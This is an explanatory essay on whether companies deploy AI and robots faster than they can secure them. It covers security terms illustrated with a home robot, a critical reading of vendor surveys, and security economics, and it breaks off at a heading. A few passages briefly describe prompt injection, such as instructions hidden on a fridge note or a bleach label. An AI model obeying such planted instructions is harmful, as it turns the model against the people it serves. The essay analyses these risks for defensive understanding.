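# Whether AI and robots are being deployed faster than they can be secured, and whether companies rely on systems that cannot be hacked

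## What it means for an AI system or a robot to be secure

Computer security is the branch of engineering that deals with people who try to make computers do things the owners have not permitted. Anderson's *What Is Security Engineering?* (2020), the opening chapter of a widely used textbook, describes the wider aim as building systems that remain dependable "in the face of malice, error, or mischance". Malice is the field's special concern, since other engineers also plan for error and mischance. The field now covers AI systems such as language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language) and the robots that such models help to steer.

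Two claims about the companies that sell AI products and robots depend on what security means. The first is that companies deploy these products faster than they can secure them, and the second is that their plans depend on systems nobody can compromise. Judging either claim requires some basic security terms, which are easiest to learn by looking at a single machine.

### A home robot and the ways into it

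A household robot might have a wheeled base, one arm, a camera, a microphone and a small onboard computer. Its owner gives it orders by voice or through a phone app. The app and the robot both connect to an account on the manufacturer's servers (the "cloud"), where the company keeps a map of the house and recent video. A language model on the same servers turns a request such as "put the plates away" into a list of movements. The robot can also unlock the front door for deliveries.

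Suppose the app requests live video by sending the robot's serial number to the server. The company's programmers made the server check that the user has logged in, but forgot to make it check that the robot belongs to that user. Anyone with an account could then enter a different serial number and look into a stranger's kitchen. This mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not permit. The public glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*. Some cover only software errors, while others include weaknesses in an organisation's procedures. The broader sense is more useful here because it includes flaws that inspecting the robot's code would not reveal, such as support staff resetting a password for any caller who knows the customer's address.

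An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. For the serial-number flaw, it could be a short program that logs in and tries one number after another. According to the engineers' association IEEE, a vulnerability causes harm only if an attacker has a path to it and is capable of exploiting it.

The paths begin at the attack surface, which is all the points where an outsider can send input to a system. (The definition in NIST's *attack surface* also covers points where an attacker can extract data.) The robot's attack surface includes the app, the cloud account, the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth radios, and the channel for software updates. The language model adds to it by processing whatever the camera and microphone pick up. An attacker could therefore hide instructions in a note on the fridge, a technique called prompt injection.

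Some flaws expose much more than a video feed. Suppose the robot installs any update that arrives over the home Wi-Fi without checking that the company wrote it. Someone on the same network could send a false update and gain root access, which is full control of the operating system, the software that runs all the other programs. The term "root" comes from the most powerful account on Unix-like systems, as IEEE's *Rootkit* explains. With root access, an attacker could watch through the camera, drive the motors and disable anything that might warn the owner. Changing the account password afterwards might not shut the attacker out, because attackers often install a rootkit, which NIST defines as a set of tools for concealing their activity and keeping their root-level access.

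A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability. If attackers learn of the update flaw while no patch exists, the flaw is a zero-day. Definitions vary slightly. NIST's *zero day attack* requires a previously unknown vulnerability, while *Zero-day (zero-hour) attack or threat*, from Virginia's state IT agency (VITA), also includes flaws for which no fix is available. Whether a fix exists matters more to the robot's owner than whether the flaw was previously known.

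A patch protects only the machines that have installed it. One engineer could fix the serial-number flaw for every household in an afternoon because it is on the company's own server, but the update flaw is in each robot. A robot that is stored in a cupboard, or whose owner keeps postponing the update, remains vulnerable after the patch is released, when attackers can study the patch to find the flaw. Companies may also have to keep issuing patches after they stop selling a product. Anderson cites a 2019 European Union law that requires sellers to maintain the digital components of their goods for two years, or longer where customers reasonably expect it. He takes that to mean ten years for cars and large kitchen appliances, so a company that sells one model for seven years would have to maintain its software for almost twenty.

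### What an attacker can take away

Security engineers usually name three things to protect: confidentiality, integrity and availability. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) divided violations the same way, into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of it, and unauthorised denial of its use.

Confidentiality is lost when someone learns what the owner wanted to keep private. For the robot, this would be the video, the floor plan, or the hours when the house is empty. Saltzer and Schroeder included "traffic analysis", in which an observer can draw conclusions from the pattern of use without reading the data. If a robot sends video every weekday until half past eight and then stops, an observer can guess when its owner leaves for work.

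Loss of integrity means that someone changes data or software without permission. An attacker could edit the map so that the top of the staircase appears as level floor, or change the list of people the robot unlocks the door for. The attacker does not need to see the information to change it. A robot's motors may act on a false entry straight away, whereas a false entry in an office computer stays in a file until somebody acts on it.

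Loss of availability means that people entitled to use a system cannot use it. Saltzer and Schroeder's examples range from crashing the computer to firing a bullet into it. A robot that stops working is a nuisance for most families, but it is more serious for someone who relies on it to bring medicine. Defending against an attack can also make a system unavailable. Anderson describes several British hospitals whose machines were infected by the WannaCry malware in May 2017. Staff shut down the networks to stop the infection from spreading, and then had to close the accident and emergency departments because X-rays reached the operating theatre through a server in a distant town. The hospitals had no backup network, although they did have standby generators. The home robot has a similar weakness, because if the company takes its servers offline to contain an attack, every robot loses the language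 model that interprets its orders.

### Secure against whom

A claim that a robot is secure is incomplete unless it specifies which attackers the robot is secure against. Anderson's *Who Is the Opponent?* (2020) advises engineers to begin by identifying the likely opponents, because nobody can protect a complex system against every possible threat and still get useful work from it at a reasonable cost. The result is a threat model, which describes the attackers a system must withstand and the access and resources they have.

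Suppose the company patches both flaws and the owner protects the account with a four-letter password. A curious neighbour with a telephone and a free evening wants to see inside the house. Saltzer and Schroeder calculated that there are 26⁴, or 456,976, possible passwords of this kind. At ten seconds a guess, the neighbour would need about 53 days without sleep to try them all, so the robot is secure against him.

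A criminal group, unlike the neighbour, has no interest in this particular house and may never touch the robot. Suppose it breaks into the manufacturer's servers and copies the file of customers' passwords, which the company has stored in scrambled form. The group can now test guesses on its own computers. At a million guesses a second, the speed Saltzer and Schroeder imagined for an attacker with a large computer, it can try every four-letter password in under half a second. The group doesn't need all the skills itself, either. According to Anderson, underground markets have since the mid-2000s let one gang write malware, another collect credentials and others turn the proceeds into cash. The same robot that was secure against the neighbour is therefore not secure against this group, though a long password and a second login step might make it so.

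Probably neither would help against a state agency. Anderson draws on the documents that Edward Snowden, a system administrator for the US National Security Agency, leaked in 2013. They describe how American agents intercepted exported network equipment, added surveillance implants and sent it on to customers under factory seals. The British agency GCHQ identified three key technical staff at the Belgian telephone company Belgacom, took over their computers when they visited sites such as LinkedIn, and used their privileges to plant malware on dozens of servers. An agency that did the same to the robot company's engineers could send its own software to customers disguised as a genuine update. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh include the line "Not much works against the intelligence community". Few families need to plan for this attacker, though Anderson adds that spies' tools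 quite often reach criminals sooner or later.

Attackers can't be ranked on a single scale. Schneier's *Adversaries* sorts them by objectives, access, resources, expertise and risk. A former partner who once lived in the house has little money or technical skill but excellent access. According to the Edinburgh slides, intimate partners also know the answers to password recovery questions. A robot could therefore resist a gang of professionals and still be vulnerable to the person who helped set it up.

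Industrial engineers have standardized this kind of reasoning in IEC 62443, a series for factory and other control systems. The series defines four security levels, and the IEC, the international body that publishes it, says they match countermeasures to the strength of a potential adversary. In the summary by the industry alliance ISAGCA, level 1 covers casual or coincidental violations, and level 2 covers deliberate attackers with simple means, generic skills and low motivation. Level 3 covers attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of control systems, and level 4 covers those who also have extended resources and high motivation. A part of a plant can have a different level for each of seven requirements. An operator might ask for level 3 in identifying users and only level 1 in data confidentiality, while a family with a camera in the kitchen would presumably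 want a higher level of confidentiality.

A security gap is the difference between the protection a deployed system has and the protection its threat model calls for. Measuring that gap also requires defining the system, because people use the word for different things. Anderson lists six meanings, from a single component up to the product together with its staff, customers and other outside users. He observes that vendors tend to mean the narrowest, while a business has to care about the widest. For example, a robot maker could truthfully advertise a secure on-board computer even if its support desk gives out new passwords over the telephone.

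### Working, safe and secure are different things

A product can be reliable or functionally safe without being secure. Reliability means that a product continues to do its job under the conditions its makers expected. Functional safety is engineering that keeps a machine from causing injury when a part fails by accident.

Anderson describes a children's watch that Europe banned in 2019. The watch sent its data to the vendor's cloud service without encryption, so an eavesdropper could download any child's location history and make the watch call any telephone number. The flaw did not stop the watch from reporting a child's position to the parents, so it may have worked perfectly well for the purpose they bought it for.

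Good performance is poor evidence of security. A company can test a robot's reliability by having it clear a table ten thousand times and counting the broken plates. But as Saltzer and Schroeder explained, design errors that open unwanted access paths go unnoticed in normal use, because normal users don't usually try those paths. They called preventing all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement", and proving that a system meets it would mean showing that its designers had anticipated every possible threat. They also warned against counting features that prevent mistakes as security. An app that asks "Are you sure?" before it opens the front door can keep the owner from opening it by accident, but a burglar using the app can simply confirm.

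Functional safety needs separate treatment because its probabilities are calculated for accidental failures. Suppose a robot's arm has two force sensors and stops if either reports too much pressure. If each sensor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in that year is one in a million, which is respectable for wear and bad luck. But an attacker with root access to the computer that reads both sensors can falsify the two readings together. The failures are then no longer independent, so an arm that passes an assessment of accidental failure fails one of deliberate attack.

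A system can also be secure but unsafe. A robot with no radio, data port or cloud account gives a remote attacker no way to connect, but it may still drop a pan of boiling water on someone's foot. Serious harm doesn't require an attacker. Anderson reports estimates that medical equipment that is hard to use safely kills a few tens of thousands of people a year in the United States, with the confusingly varied controls of infusion pumps as the biggest single problem.

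Safety and security sometimes conflict. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that a protection mechanism refuse permission when it fails, which is sound advice for a file of salaries. But if a robot's arm has trapped a visitor's hand, the arm should open without requiring the owner's password. A sensible designer lets anyone in the room stop the machine, and accepts that someone may stop it out of mischief.

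The same distinction applies to language models. A model that mistakes a bottle of bleach for washing-up liquid is unreliable, and somebody may get hurt. If it picks the bleach because a stranger hid an instruction on the label, the result may look identical, but it is a security failure, and better recognition of bottles will not fix it.

### Two claims that can come apart

The claim about speed is that companies release AI products and robots while a security gap remains, and that releases outpace the work to close it. Anderson, using the National Security Agency's terms, calls a component trusted if its failure can break the security policy, and trustworthy if it will not fail. The robot company's update server is trusted whether or not it is trustworthy. The claim about dependence, that companies rely on systems nobody can compromise, means that they have planned as if their trusted systems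 were trustworthy.

A manufacturer might ship a home robot in time for Christmas even though its engineers know of unfixed login flaws. Because its managers expect hackers to break in, they have limited the arm's force with a separate circuit that no software can alter, kept the home's door code away from the language model, bought insurance, and rehearsed disconnecting every robot within an hour. This company has shipped the product faster than it could secure it, but it isn't relying on the robot being impossible to hack.

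A slower rival spends two years paying a red team, people who attack the robot with the company's permission to find its weaknesses. The company fixes everything they report, and at release the robot is secure against the attacks in its threat model. But every robot will accept any software signed with the company's single digital key, no separate circuit limits the arm, and nobody has planned for the theft of the key. This company did not rush, but its business depends on that key staying secret. Other companies might both rush and depend on a single secret, or do neither.

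Older literature supports the first company's pessimism, though not necessarily its timetable. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that "no one knows how to build a system without flaws", and offered eight design principles that reduce the number of flaws and the damage each can do. One principle, least privilege, is that a program gets only the access its task requires. For example, a careful designer does not give the door code to a language model whose only task is clearing plates.

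The two claims need different evidence. A count of vulnerabilities in products on sale is relevant to whether deployment is outpacing security, but it doesn't show what the sellers expected or how they had prepared. Whether a company relies on a system being impossible to hack can be judged from its preparations for a break-in, such as separate limits on the machine, backups, ways to detect an intruder, insurance and a rehearsed shutdown. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification under stated assumptions, can make one component far more trustworthy, but such preparations are still needed. Saltzer and Schroeder cautioned that a narrow concentration on protection mechanisms, "especially those logically impossible to defeat", may produce false confidence in the system as a whole.

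## What "faster than they can secure it" claims, and what the surveys show

The claim that companies deploy AI faster than they can secure it can mean at least three things. The backlog reading is that programmers add flaws to a product faster than they fix them. The known-weakness reading is that a company launches a product despite a serious problem that its engineers know about but haven't solved. The missing-controls reading is that organisations start to use AI before they have the rules, monitoring and restrictions to control it. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a company could fix every ordinary flaw within a week and still sell a product with one weakness that nobody knows how to remove.

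The word "they" can also refer to different organisations. The company that makes a product is mainly responsible for backlogs and known weaknesses, while the organisations that use it are mainly responsible for missing controls. One such user is a bank that lets an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line) answer customers' complaints. Most of the surveys cover users, so the results apply only indirectly to AI laboratories and robot makers.

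Each reading needs its own evidence. The backlog reading needs counts of flaws found and fixed over many months. It is right if the number of open flaws of similar severity keeps rising, and wrong if that number stays level while releases speed up. A single day's count isn't enough, because every large program has some open flaws. For a known weakness, the best evidence is a dated record from before the launch, such as an engineer's test report, together with proof that the product went on sale without a fix. The company could answer that another safeguard kept the weakness from doing harm. To test the missing-controls reading, a researcher would compare the day an organisation put an AI system into use with the day its controls began to work. That reading would be wrong if most organisations had tested their controls first.

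### A backlog can grow while the team works just as hard

Suppose every release of a home robot's phone app adds five exploitable flaws, and the maker's security team fixes 30 flaws a month. At six releases a month, the team fixes flaws as fast as they are added, so the backlog stays the same size. At twelve releases, the app gains 60 flaws a month and the backlog grows by 30. If the backlog started at zero, 360 flaws are open after a year, and a team that fixes them in order will need another twelve months to reach the newest one.

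The team still fixes 30 flaws a month, so a manager who watches only that number will see nothing wrong. But a growing backlog doesn't prove that the danger to customers is growing. If one in five of the 60 new flaws each month could let an attacker do serious harm, a team that can recognise those 12 has time to fix them all and 18 others. The backlog would still grow by 30 flaws a month, but they would be minor.

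Something similar seems to have happened to software in general. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion records from Qualys, which sells vulnerability-management software. The records concern flaws that attackers already use, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists in a public catalogue. One flaw on a thousand machines counts as a thousand instances. Over four years, the yearly total rose from 68.7 million instances to 527.3 million. Organisations closed more instances in 2025 than in any earlier year, and the median time from detection to closure held at nine days, but the number still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw grew from 31 million to 184 million.

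Those figures are less bleak as proportions. Dividing the open instances by the totals suggests that the share still open after 28 days fell from about 45% at the start of the period to 35% in 2025, although it had been 27% in 2024. The totals would also rise if Qualys's customers scanned more machines. Abbasi concludes that extra staff or tools cannot close the gap and that organisations need automated repair, which Qualys sells.

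Verizon's annual breach report, to which Qualys contributed, has a similar result. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. This median is far longer than Abbasi's, presumably because it measures something broader than a single closure. The figures cover about 13,000 organisations. CyberScoop quotes Verizon's researchers as blaming "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time for patching all of them". The data predate the surge in the use of AI to find flaws, so it can't explain the decline.

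These records show how slowly customers install patches, not how fast makers write them. For makers, the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes two programs that paid outsiders to report flaws, one for the data-transfer tool cURL and a similar one called HackerOne IBB. Both closed under a backlog of reports. The backlog reading therefore has decent support as a description of software, but none of this evidence is specific to AI.

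Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) draws on scans of more than 1,200 organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Orca's product scans the servers that its customers rent from cloud companies. Of 104,390 alerts about AI software components with an available fix, 104,284 (99.9%) were open. Orca concludes that defenders apply roughly one in a thousand available fixes.

That conclusion follows only if the total includes alerts that customers had already dealt with. Orca describes the total as alerts "that could be closed today", which suggests that it leaves out most of the closed ones. If so, nearly all the alerts counted would be open, no matter what share of alerts customers eventually close.

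Orca's category of AI components is also broad. It includes Pillow, which handles images, and numpy, which does arithmetic, both of which programmers used long before language models. A medium-severity numpy flaw from 2021 was still present at 47% of the organisations using AI. AI projects have the familiar problem of old components that nobody updates. More worryingly, attackers could find a public exploit for 50.1% of the alerts, compared with 0.2% in Orca's 2024 report, so they need less skill than before to use the same neglected flaws.

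### Shipping with a flaw that somebody knows about

The surveys contain less evidence about known weaknesses. Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, questioned more than 1,500 security managers and developers. According to CIO Influence, 81% knowingly ship vulnerable code, down from 91% in 2024. The finding covers software of every kind, so the practice is not limited to AI. It also includes both developers who release a program with a minor flaw and a patch already scheduled, and those who knowingly leave every customer's video open to strangers.

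Aikido Security, which sells security testing, asked a more relevant question for its *State of AI in Pentesting* report. In that survey, 51% of respondents said that testing either delays their releases or leads teams to ship while accepting a known risk. (The report's main text gives 64% for what looks like the same finding.) Delaying a release puts security ahead of speed, while shipping with a known risk does the opposite, so the combined percentage is not evidence for or against the claim.

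Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026) has better evidence that people raise concerns and are overruled. In a survey for the company's TrendAI business, 67% of respondents said they had felt pressure to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven called the concerns "extreme" but said their organisation had overridden them. The second figure matters more, because people can feel pressure and still refuse. Even so, it doesn't show whether the concern was about a flaw in the product, staff pasting contracts into it, or something else.

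AI would differ from ordinary software if it had a serious, known weakness that no patch could remove. The obvious candidate is prompt injection, which companies knew about when they launched their AI agents, but judging how serious it is requires technical tests rather than opinion surveys.

### Using AI before the controls are ready

The missing-controls reading has the most survey evidence. When Cisco announced its *State of AI Security 2026*, it reported that 83% of the organisations it surveyed planned to deploy AI agents, while only 29% felt ready to do so securely. Cisco dates this mismatch to the start of 2025. The 83% figure measures plans to deploy agents, so it may include companies that found they were unready and waited.

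Later surveys asked about systems that were already running. TechInformed reports that in one, conducted by the research firm Cybersecurity Insiders for the security company Check Point, 64% of the organisations had agents in pilot or production. Only 17% had broadly deployed controls that work while an AI application is running, such as checks on a model's inputs, outputs and access to tools. Fifty-six percent had no formal security tests for these applications or tested them only ad hoc. Although 45% had written an AI security policy, only 14% actively enforced and audited theirs.

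In Trend Micro's survey, 57% of respondents agreed that AI is advancing more quickly than they can secure it. In the same survey, 38% had comprehensive AI policies, and 31% said they could not properly observe or audit their AI agents. Pentera, another seller of security tests, surveyed security chiefs in North America. SecurityBrief's *CISOs warn AI adoption outpaces ability to secure it* (2026) reports that two-thirds of them had limited visibility into how their organisations used AI. Three-quarters were protecting AI with controls designed for other purposes, and 11% had tools made for securing it. Older controls aren't necessarily bad, though. Least privilege is decades old, and it limits a hijacked AI agent just as it limits a hijacked payroll program.

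In a 2026 poll by the professional association ISACA, only 12% of respondents said that their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding its AI systems and tested it regularly. Some 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, but this is less damning than it first appears, because someone else in their organisation may know.

Orca's scans avoid that difficulty because they record settings rather than opinions. Among organisations using Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, 57% had not configured its guardrails, which filter what a model receives and produces, though some may have used other filters. On SageMaker, Amazon's service for building models, Orca reports that 80% of organisations kept all five insecure default settings. One of those settings leaves out a newer protection for the server's credentials,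 yet the report's own table shows 47.9% of SageMaker users without that protection. The share with all five settings can't exceed the share with any one of them, so the two figures conflict unless Orca counted different things.

Of the ten security measures in the same table, six worsened and four improved between the 2024 and 2026 reports. This contradicts the claim in Orca's *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026) that the gap widened "on nearly every metric". The share of organisations with unsafely stored Anthropic keys (passwords that programs use to reach a model) rose from 13% to 40%, but the share for the model-sharing site Hugging Face fell from 35% to 24.9%. The share of SageMaker users who left root access switched on also fell, from 98% to 75.8%.

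Verizon's data on staff behaviour also come from monitoring. Use of AI tools that an employer hasn't approved, often called shadow AI, became the third most common non-malicious action by insiders in Verizon's records of data leaks, after its share grew fourfold in a year. This is probably the clearest evidence that AI is being adopted faster than employers can control it, because an employer can't properly control a tool it doesn't know its staff are using.

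None of this shows whether organisations *cannot* secure their AI or merely do not. Orca's chief executive writes that the necessary controls exist and that organisations skip basic precautions to move faster. In Pentera's survey, the most common obstacle was a lack of expertise, which 50% mentioned. An organisation with no one who understands AI agents may be unable to secure them this year, even if it only needs to change one setting.

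### Who asked the questions

Most of these surveys come from companies that sell a remedy for the problem they describe. The two exceptions are a World Economic Forum survey and an official British survey. AB magazine, from the accountancy body ACCA, gives the sample for the World Economic Forum survey.

| Source | Whom it covers | Date | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aikido Security | 200 security leaders and 200 engineering leaders | 2026 | Security testing |
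| Check Point, via TechInformed | 1,042 security and IT professionals | Early 2026 | Network and cloud security |
| Pentera, via SecurityBrief | 300 security leaders | Published February 2026 | Security testing |
| Trend Micro | 3,700 business and IT decision makers | Published March 2026 | AI and cloud security |
| Orca Security | Scans of over 1,200 organisations | April to June 2026 | Cloud security |
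| World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) | 804 executives, officials and academics | Published January 2026 | No security product, though its partner Accenture sells security consulting |
| DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) | 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities | August to December 2025 | Nothing |

A survey's sponsor can get a useful headline without inventing anything, because it chooses the questions and which answers to put first. In Check Point's survey, 77% of organisations had changed their security strategy because of AI, and 26% had an architecture that was ready or nearly ready for it. TechInformed presents the difference as a "51-point gap". But changing strategy is a sensible response to being unready, so the difference between the two figures has no clear meaning.

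The surveys are also less independent of one another than they appear. Sapio Research ran surveys for both Trend Micro and Aikido. Cybersecurity Insiders ran Check Point's survey and produced the *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), a survey of 1,253 security professionals that the security vendor Netskope publishes. If one of these research firms draws on a panel of unusually worried people, the same bias could affect several vendors' surveys.

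Self-reported readiness is a poor substitute for a record of break-ins, because security chiefs can be anxious even when their company is well protected, or confident because they haven't checked for problems. Answers also depend on rank. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a training organisation, half of the leaders said their organisation had a formal AI risk programme, but only 36% of practitioners agreed, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The practitioners might be uninformed, or the programme might exist mainly on paper.

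Questions about incidents should produce firmer evidence, but sponsors define an incident so differently that the results are hard to use. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds AI Trust Eroding Amid Security Risks* (2025) covers a survey by the software vendor AvePoint, in which more than 75% of organisations had suffered an AI-related breach. In Check Point's survey, 54% had confirmed an AI-related incident. These included unapproved use of AI by staff (41%) and attackers' use of AI to write phishing messages or make fake videos (37%), though a company can receive such a phishing message without having failed to secure any AI product.

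The British survey used a random sample, weighted to match the country's businesses, and found that 43% had noticed a breach or attack *of any kind* in the past year. Among large businesses the figure was 69%. AvePoint's figure for AI-related breaches alone is higher than both, so its respondents either were very unlike ordinary companies or defined "breach" broadly.

The overall British figure was the same as the year before and lower than the 50% recorded the year before that, even though AI use was spreading over the whole period. This is weak evidence against the claim about speed, because phishing, which 38% of businesses experienced, dominates the total, and businesses can report only what they notice. A modest number of hijacked AI agents would hardly change the total.

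### Whether a halted project counts for or against the claim

Aikido's best-known result is that 76% of organisations had to stop, restrict or roll back "AI-driven behavior" in the past year over security or safety concerns. ITPro's *Three quarters of firms have halted AI projects* describes this as halting whole projects. But a company that stopped its coding assistant from deleting files would answer yes to Aikido's question without having halted any project.

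The answer also combines evidence for and against the claim. If a company stops a system before release because a test went badly, its controls have worked, which counts against the claim. Withdrawing a system that customers were already using supports the claim because the company deployed it too early, although it was at least monitoring the system. A restriction could count either way. Aikido reads the interventions as a sign that organisations "are paying attention" and worries more about those that aren't. A company that never intervened may have had no problems to correct, or no means of noticing them.

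Aikido found that the figure rises with the pace of releases, from 49% among teams that ship monthly or less often to 65% for weekly, 82% for daily and 98% for several times a day. A team that releases more often has more chances for something to go wrong, so the figure could rise even if speed made no single release riskier. If every release has the same chance *p* of leading to an intervention, the chance of at least one intervention in *n* releases is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a team with 12 releases a year, a 49% chance implies that *p* is about 5.5%. At that rate, about 95% of the weekly teams, with 52 releases each, should have intervened at least once. Only 65% had, which implies a chance of about 2% per release.

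Fast teams may intervene less often per release than slow ones. Their releases are probably smaller, and they may also miss more problems. Only 21% of Aikido's respondents check security on every release, while 76% deploy significant changes at least weekly. A count that separated interventions before release from those after it would be far more informative.

### Faster than what came before

All software ships with flaws, so some gap between AI's deployment and its security is to be expected. The gap is specific to AI only if it is wider than it was for earlier technologies, or closes more slowly. Pentera's survey offers a rough comparison between AI and companies' other systems. In it, 44% of security leaders said AI security was behind the rest of their organisation's security programme. Most didn't say so, even though the survey came from a company with something to sell them.

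The best evidence that organisations are catching up comes from the World Economic Forum, which asked whether they had a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them. The share answering yes rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. That 64% comprises 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that assess them only once, which leaves about a third with no process. In ISACA's polls, the share of organisations with a formal AI policy rose from 28% to 38% in a year, and another ISACA article reports that the share offering AI training to all employees rose from 22% to 33%. A process can be anything from a serious inspection to a box-ticking form, but one would not expect these increases if adoption were simply outpacing controls.

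Official British figures give the most useful baseline for the missing-controls reading. Among businesses that use AI, are adopting it or are considering it, 24% have security practices for managing its risks. Those only considering AI may reasonably not have written any rules yet. Among all British businesses, the share with basic technical controls in all five areas of the government's Cyber Essentials scheme is also 24%. Only 30% had carried out a cybersecurity risk assessment, and 34% had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days. Among large businesses, 70% cover all five areas, but most small firms adopting AI are adding it to computers they hadn't properly secured.

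## Why a company may ship a product before it is secure

A company may release a product with security flaws because its managers expect a delay to cost more than a break-in. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical failures do. He reasoned that buyers cannot tell secure products from insecure ones, early sellers tend to win the market, and much of the harm from a break-in falls on people outside the company. If all three premises are true, a company can profit from rushing even when its engineers know how an attacker could get in.

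### Buyers who cannot tell good from bad

For the first premise, Anderson uses the economist George Akerlof's model of a used-car market. Suppose 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones ("lemons") are worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which, so buyers offer the average, $2,000. Nobody with a good car will sell at that price. Once buyers realise that only lemons are on offer, the price falls to $1,000.

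The same could happen with home robots. If one manufacturer spends an extra $200 per robot on secure updates, customers who can't see the difference will buy a rival's cheaper robot. Unlike Akerlof's sellers, who know the quality of what they are selling, a software company may not know how many flaws its product has. But it has little reason to look for them if customers won't pay more for a product that has been checked.

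Buyers can get expert help. A bank can hire its own testers, and a laboratory can certify products for people who can't test them. But Anderson sees a problem in who pays the laboratory. Under an early American scheme, the Orange Book, the government evaluated products that it intended to rely on. European officials later let sellers choose and pay the evaluator, and the international Common Criteria scheme kept that arrangement, so a seller could look for the evaluator who asked the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over Common Criteria evaluations, and he found the scheme unsatisfactory in all of them. Disputes are a biased sample, but sellers do have an incentive to choose lenient evaluators. The premise that buyers can't judge a product's security is probably much truer of a family buying a robot than of a bank buying software.

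### The advantage of being early

Anderson gives three reasons why early sellers can win technology markets. Many products become more useful as more people use them, the first copy costs far more than later ones, and customers find it expensive to switch. He writes that in such a market it is rational to say "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

The same pressures affect a product's design. A new platform needs outside programmers to write applications for it, and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson observes that the Windows NT operating system had respectable access controls, but they often made no difference because most applications ran with administrator privileges or needed similarly dangerous powers. The makers of AI agents face a similar temptation, since an agent that can open every file is more convenient than one that keeps asking for permission.

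Anderson acknowledges that economists dispute parts of this theory. Arriving early also doesn't guarantee success. Microsoft Word, one of his examples of a dominant product, was not the first word processor. Credit cards took almost two decades to become popular, so a three-month lead would hardly have mattered. Not all AI products have strong network effects, either. A family gains little when its neighbours buy the same robot, although the manufacturer might use recordings from many homes to improve its software.

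Managers may rush to release a product because they believe that being early brings an advantage, even where it does not. Two-thirds of respondents to Trend Micro's survey reported pressure to approve AI despite security concerns, which is consistent with such a belief.

### When someone else pays for the break-in

Anderson's best evidence for the third premise comes from cash machines. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud. The countries differed in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that who is liable for fraud can matter more than how much is spent on security.

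Sometimes the victim has no connection with the seller. *Information Security Economics* reports that the researchers Camp and Wolfram compared insecure computers to air pollution, because someone who connects one to the internet, like someone who burns coal, doesn't suffer all the harm it causes. An attacker who took over 10,000 home robots could use them to flood a hospital's website with traffic. The hospital never bought a robot, so it can't punish the manufacturer by choosing a different brand.

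A company that ships an insecure product can lose customers, pay for recalls and face lawsuits, and a large business customer can insist on compensation in its contract. But these costs come after the launch, and compensation rarely reaches everyone who was harmed.

### How much protection is worth buying

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models how much a company should spend on security. Let *v* be the probability of a breach without further spending, *L* the company's loss if a breach happens, and *z* the further amount it spends. The probability of a breach after that spending is S(*z*, *v*). The company wants to minimise *z* + S(*z*, *v*)*L*, its spending plus the loss it still expects, so it should stop when another dollar of security would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss.

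The best amount to spend depends on the breach function. Suppose each extra dollar reduces the remaining probability by the same proportion. Then S = *v*e^(−*cz*), where *c* measures how well the spending works and e is about 2.718. The total cost is lowest when *z* = ln(*cvL*)/*c*. If *k* stands for *cvL*, the best spending as a share of the expected loss *vL* is ln(*k*)/*k*. This share peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when *k* equals e. Gordon and Loeb studied two classes of breach function, one with this exponential form and another that approaches it, and the best spending never exceeds this share in either class.

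A company with a 10% chance of a breach that would cost $10 million has an expected loss of $1 million, so it should spend at most about $368,000 on security. If its defences are effective enough to justify spending that much, they cut the chance of a breach to about 3.7%. The company still expects to lose $368,000, which makes its total cost $736,000 instead of $1 million. It accepts the remaining risk because reducing it further would cost more than it would save.

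If the company bears only $1 million of the $10 million loss, and customers and strangers bear the rest, its own expected loss is $100,000 and the ceiling falls to about $36,800. But with the same defences as before, the first dollar spent would prevent $2.72 of expected loss in total, and only 27 cents of that would be the company's. Its cheapest choice is therefore to spend nothing, which leaves other people with an expected loss of $900,000.

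The formula leaves out such people because *L* is the loss to the firm itself, as *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* (Farrow, 2016) makes clear. The formula also assumes that a little money always buys a little security. Some repairs, such as replacing a secret key that every robot shares, achieve nothing until they are complete. If a replacement costs $900,000 and would remove an expected loss of $1 million, and spending less would achieve nothing, the company should spend 90% of the expected loss. Later researchers found breach functions for which the best spending is close to 100% of the expected loss.

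Other assumptions fail for new products in particular. A company selling its first robot has no history of breaches from which to estimate *v*. Attackers can acquire better tools after the launch, which raises *v* even if the product doesn't change. A start-up with $2 million in assets would go bankrupt before it lost $10 million. And where nobody knows how to fix a flaw, *c* is close to zero, so spending on a fix is pointless and the choice is whether to restrict the product or delay it.

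The model does not cover the choice between shipping now and waiting, because it includes money but not time. If a three-month delay would cost the company $2 million in profit, the company would lose money by waiting, even if the delay removed the entire $1 million risk and the company bore all of that risk.

### What made Microsoft stop

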